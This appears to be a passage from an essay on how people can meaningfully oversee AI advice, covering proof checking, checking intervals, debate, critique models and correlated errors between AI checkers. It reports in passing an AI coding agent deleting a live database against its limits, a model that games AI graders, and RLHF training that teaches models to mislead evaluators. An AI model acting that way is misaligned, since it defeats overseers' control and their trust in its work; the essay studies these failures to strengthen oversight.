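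| Overseers meet every limit | The organisation leaves the errors they miss off its list | Which errors turn up when specialists reread ordinary cases blind |

A regulator checking whether radiologists have looked at the AI's hidden advice needs a fair comparison. Suppose the advice wrongly calls some scans clear, and half of a department's supposedly unaided conclusions on those scans also say "clear". The radiologists may have looked at the advice, or they may have missed the clots on their own. The regulator should therefore include equally difficult scans on which the advice correctly reports a clot. If the department misses only 20% of those clots, its radiologists have probably been looking at the advice.

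The clause lets an organisation write its own list of the errors it relies on people to catch, so it may be tempted to leave some off. A hospital could say that it relies on radiologists to catch the AI's false flags but not the clots it misses. The regulator should then ask what does catch those clots. If the hospital has no answer, patients have no protection against that error, and the hospital may also struggle to claim that a person meaningfully reviews the scans the AI marks as clear.

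Keeping a record can also discourage overseers from using their authority. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. They feared punishment for mistakes, so they rarely went against the algorithm. An organisation can reduce this fear by recording acceptances in as much detail as rejections and reviewing a random sample of both. It should also tell staff in advance that a single missed test case will lead to a retest, not disciplinary action.

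## Advice no person could have worked out alone

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used its AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. No mathematician had found a proof, so nobody who accepts the result meets the ability reading of counterfactual independence. They don't meet the same-answer reading either, because without the AI they would have had to say that they didn't know. Yet most people would say that humans have overseen this result carefully, since the proof-checking program Lean has verified the proof and Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

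An overseer could have met the standard under the same-answer reading only by ignoring the proof. Both readings become less useful as AI improves, because they rule out the conclusions that people could not have reached alone, which are the most valuable ones.

The ability reading still makes sense for work people can do themselves, such as looking for clots when the detection software is down. For conclusions no person could reach alone, only the wrong-advice and checking readings still apply. In those cases the wrong-advice reading depends on checking, because an overseer with no view of their own can reject wrong advice for a good reason only if they examine it and find a fault.

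### The cost of repeating the work

Even when people could do the work alone, having them repeat it is becoming very time-consuming. The evaluation group METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

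Suppose an organisation has people work through a random 5% of cases before they see the AI's advice. For 1,000 scans at ten minutes each, checking the sample takes about eight hours. For 1,000 tasks at 27 hours each, it takes 1,350 hours, roughly three-quarters of one person's working year. Long tasks create the same problem for METR's own tests. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

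The 27-hour figure is rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that differences between the people who supply the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend is more secure, since the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

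A model with a 27-hour horizon also fails half the tasks of that length, so someone does need to check its work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, calculate how far apart the checks on a long task can be. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least $p$, provided that all the earlier steps were correct. The chance that $L$ steps in a row are all correct is then at least $p^L$. If the organisation wants that chance to be at least $\tau$, the longest safe stretch between checks is:

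$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is 50%, someone has to check every 13 steps. Raising the target to 90% means checking every two steps. With steps that are 99% reliable, the same 90% target requires a check only every ten steps. The organisation has to check many steps before it can estimate $p$, the reliability of each step, and some actions need a check whatever the formula gives. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database when nobody was supposed to change the code.

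### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If they try dividing by the prime numbers in order, they reach 83 on the 23rd division. If they are given the answer, 83 × 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking widens quickly as the numbers grow. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets today's computers recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

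Other answers about factors are harder to check. If an AI reports that 8,053 is prime, the overseer has no factors to multiply and needs 24 divisions to confirm it. For a large number, the AI could supply a short proof that it is prime, but nobody knows how to write a short proof that a scan contains no clot.

The wording of the task matters too. If the task doesn't require both factors to be greater than 1, then 1 × 8,051 is a useless answer that multiplication would still confirm as correct.

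### What a proof checker leaves to people

People can check a proof with Lean, just as they can check a number's factors by multiplying them. Someone writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and Lean tests whether each step follows from the ones before. If they all do, a mathematician who could never have found the proof can be confident that the formal theorem is true.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean catches this kind of mistake, which a tired reader can miss. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but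 the three withdrawn ones did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the mathematicians' blog Xena.

Lean does not check whether the formal theorem is the one the paper announces. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 OpenAI theorems had Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that the code did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code would have thought the check covered much more than it did.

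OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture shows the same gap on a smaller scale. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying manuscripts also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the theorem Lean accepted does not cover that.

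Someone who receives a machine-checked proof could do the following:

1. Rebuild the code on their own computer, and confirm that the proof has no gaps and adds no assumptions of its own.
2. Read the final theorem and every definition it depends on.
3. Compare the theorem with what the paper announces.
4. Try the definitions on simple cases with known answers, to catch slips like the missing "greater than 1".

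Software can do nearly all of the first task. The others require someone who knows what the theorem should mean, which takes expertise, but far less than finding the proof would have. Xena also mentions a past flaw in Lean, the kind that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. This is one reason to value human readers even after the check.

For some theorems, much of the difficulty lies in the definitions. Later in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof checker Lean can verify that a formal object has certain properties, but people have to decide whether that object is what physicists mean by the theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills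 Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues added that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, which proof checkers do not assess.

### When the check becomes possible

Few organisations get advice in the form of a proof. For other advice, an overseer's options depend largely on when the evidence becomes available.

| When people can check the advice | Example | What the overseer can examine today |
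|---|---|---|
| Now | A proof, or two invoices that the software has paired as duplicates | The conclusion itself |
| Only after later outcomes | A forecast that a prisoner will reoffend | The adviser's record on earlier cases |
| Not in time | Whether to close every school at the start of a new epidemic | The facts and assumptions behind the conclusion |

People can use advice they couldn't have produced themselves if they can check it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that invented training methods to reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measure these faults, so people could score each method without having thought of it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours, and starting the agents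 off with human ideas did not help.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can delegate tasks with an easily verified score even to an AI they don't trust. That is right only as far as the score measures what they want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at going after what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by testing the methods on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, on larger models, and in simulated conversations.

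When advice can be checked only after later outcomes, an overseer has to rely on a track record, and records go out of date. If it takes two years to learn whether a forecast came true and the supplier replaces the model every six months, the latest results always come from a model four versions old. Outcomes may also measure the wrong thing. *IdeaTaste*, by Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), had six AI models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but were far behind on concrete approaches. However, the same comparison would also have given a low score to a brilliant proposal that no human team thought of.

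An overseer can't fully check some advice before having to act on it. If a government closes schools, it will learn how many people died but not how many would have died with the schools open, and it can't wait for the death count before deciding. The overseer can still check parts of the advice, such as whether the cited studies exist and whether the arithmetic is right. Li and colleagues report that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

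*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that every important choice come with a condition, which an outsider can test, under which it would have gone the other way. An AI that recommends closing schools might specify that it would recommend keeping them open if children pass on the disease at less than half the adult rate. The government could commission a survey to measure that rate. It could also give the AI a rate below the threshold and see whether the recommendation changes. A change would show the government what the advice depends on, though the advice may still be bad. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was not the real one.

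### Helping a weaker judge

To help people assess advice they could not have worked out alone, researchers have tried having a second AI argue against it. In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. The researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

Researchers must know the right answer to score such an experiment, so they usually handicap the judge instead of finding a question nobody can answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. When weaker AI models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine,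 so the judges had some reliable evidence.

These judges would have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them, whereas an overseer facing an advanced proof can read every page and still not understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with AI judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat answering directly when the judge lacked the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was merely less capable. The 88% is therefore a poor guide to how debate would work on a proof or an unfamiliar treatment.

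Judges may also start with firm opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Some heard two AIs debate, while others heard one AI argue for an assigned side. Debate raised accuracy by about 10% overall. The improvement was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics who had started out wrong, who had the most to gain. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

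Having an AI write a critique takes fewer resources. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to point out bugs in code. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

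How well people can check an AI's answers depends partly on what it shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) found that people verifying facts relied too much on an AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only the search results and evidence it had found worked better. Lumbroso reviews experiments with similar results. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, while a source they could look up or an inconsistency they could notice helped them tell the two apart.

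Training can teach an AI to mislead the people who judge it, even if no one intends this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval, then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept their wrong answers, by 24.1% on questions about stories and 18.3% on programming problems. A hospital could get the same result if it chose between two AI systems by asking its radiologists which one's explanations were more convincing.

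Much about these methods is still unknown. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as research questions whether more time helps people judge AI answers and whether being able to question the stronger model helps. The decisive experiment would use advice that is beyond every expert, but nobody can run it because nobody could score that advice.

### Judging research proposals

If people struggle to judge such advice, an AI might do it for them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Groups of four experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

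| Agreement with the chosen answers | |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| Best model (Claude Fable 5) | 60% |
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |

Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

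These percentages measure agreement with other people's preferences, since there is no correct answer to compare against. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which seems too little for a considered opinion. The test also shares a flaw with the same-answer reading. If a model became better than researchers at choosing research, its score would drop each time it was right and they were wrong.

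Models do much better where experiments produce a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate program wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best of the human experts using less than half the computing power. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed in its tests useful.

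People therefore seem to have most to contribute in choosing which problems to work on. But people also set the standard in two of these comparisons, so a lasting gap could mean that the models' judgement is poor or that it differs from people's.

### A second AI as the independent check

Suppose a hospital has two AI checkers, each of which misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, 6% get past both.

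| Out of 1,000 errors | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The first checker misses | 100 | 100 |
| The second checker misses | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 10 | 60 |

Testing each checker separately gives 10% in both columns, so the hospital has to test the second checker on errors the first missed. To collect 60 of those, it needs about 600 planted errors.

Evidence from language models suggests that shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would match 33% of the time. The 60% measures something different from the figure in the table, because it covers only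 questions that both models got wrong. It shows that agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their errors were independent.

The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying the second checker from another company may not help much. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. An AI may review another favourably partly because both learned the same habits from the same data.

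Giving a checker different information helps more reliably than using a different model. Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave exactly the same record and only one contains an error, no checker that reads only the record can be right about both, so adding more or cleverer checkers of this kind doesn't help. For example, a simple program with access to a library catalogue can tell whether a plausible reference is real, but ten AIs reading only the paper's bibliography cannot. For a medical scan, the extra information might be a blood test, an earlier scan or a phone call to the ward.

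A second AI can still be worth having, because missing 6% of errors is better than missing 10%, but the hospital shouldn't report a miss rate of 1%.

### Independence about goals

If people cannot reach an AI's conclusions themselves or always check them, they might still decide independently what the AI should try to achieve. Li and colleagues defend a version of this. They accept that software can take over routine checking once someone has validated it, but argue that people must authorise and revise an AI's goals and standards. Their argument is more about authority than skill, since an AI that set its own standards might do excellent work that nobody had asked for.

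Lumbroso offers an illustration from his own experience, in which he had several AIs build a complete mobile app in a programming language he never needed to read. He knew what the app had to let people do, so he tested each function, looked at screenshots and read the reasons for each choice. When the text was too small, he explained that users had to read the screen in one second, and the AIs could apply that principle to later screens. But he could check only what he could see, so his tests would have missed a security flaw that left every function working.

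An overseer who sets the goal "keep users' data safe" but can't recognise a security flaw can't tell whether the AI has met it. Separating goals from conclusions therefore helps only if the overseer has some way to find out whether the results serve the goals. In Lumbroso's case, that would have meant hiring a security specialist or running an automated test.

People's own standards also need scrutiny. Lumbroso describes a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges used their discretion differently depending on race, even when defendants had the same risk score. The state did not require judges to record reasons that an outsider could assess, so the pattern emerged only when economists later analysed the cases together. The judges' independence from the algorithm did not leave the defendants better off.

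A deeper objection is that advice can change people's goals as well as their conclusions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. An adviser can have the same effect by choosing what to measure. A council that wants children to be able to walk to school might ask an AI how to improve transport. If the AI presents every option with its effect on average driving time, the councillors may soon be arguing about driving time instead.

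The objection is sound, but requiring advice to leave people's goals unchanged would repeat the mistake of the same-answer reading, because advice sometimes changes a goal for a good reason. A council that wants to ban cars from the centre should probably reconsider if it learns that disabled residents would lose their only way to reach the hospital. The councillors can check that fact, but they can't point to anything they learned from seeing driving times in the first column.

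The councillors can adapt the procedure for scans. Before consulting the AI, they write down what they want, what they would give up for it, and what they would refuse to accept. Afterwards they record any change and the fact that prompted it. Someone who has not seen the advice then checks whether the fact is true and whether it supports the change. A larger organisation can also show the same options to two randomly chosen groups, with driving times in the first column for one group and children's safety in the first column for the other. If the groups' priorities differ by more than chance would explain, the order of the columns has influenced them.
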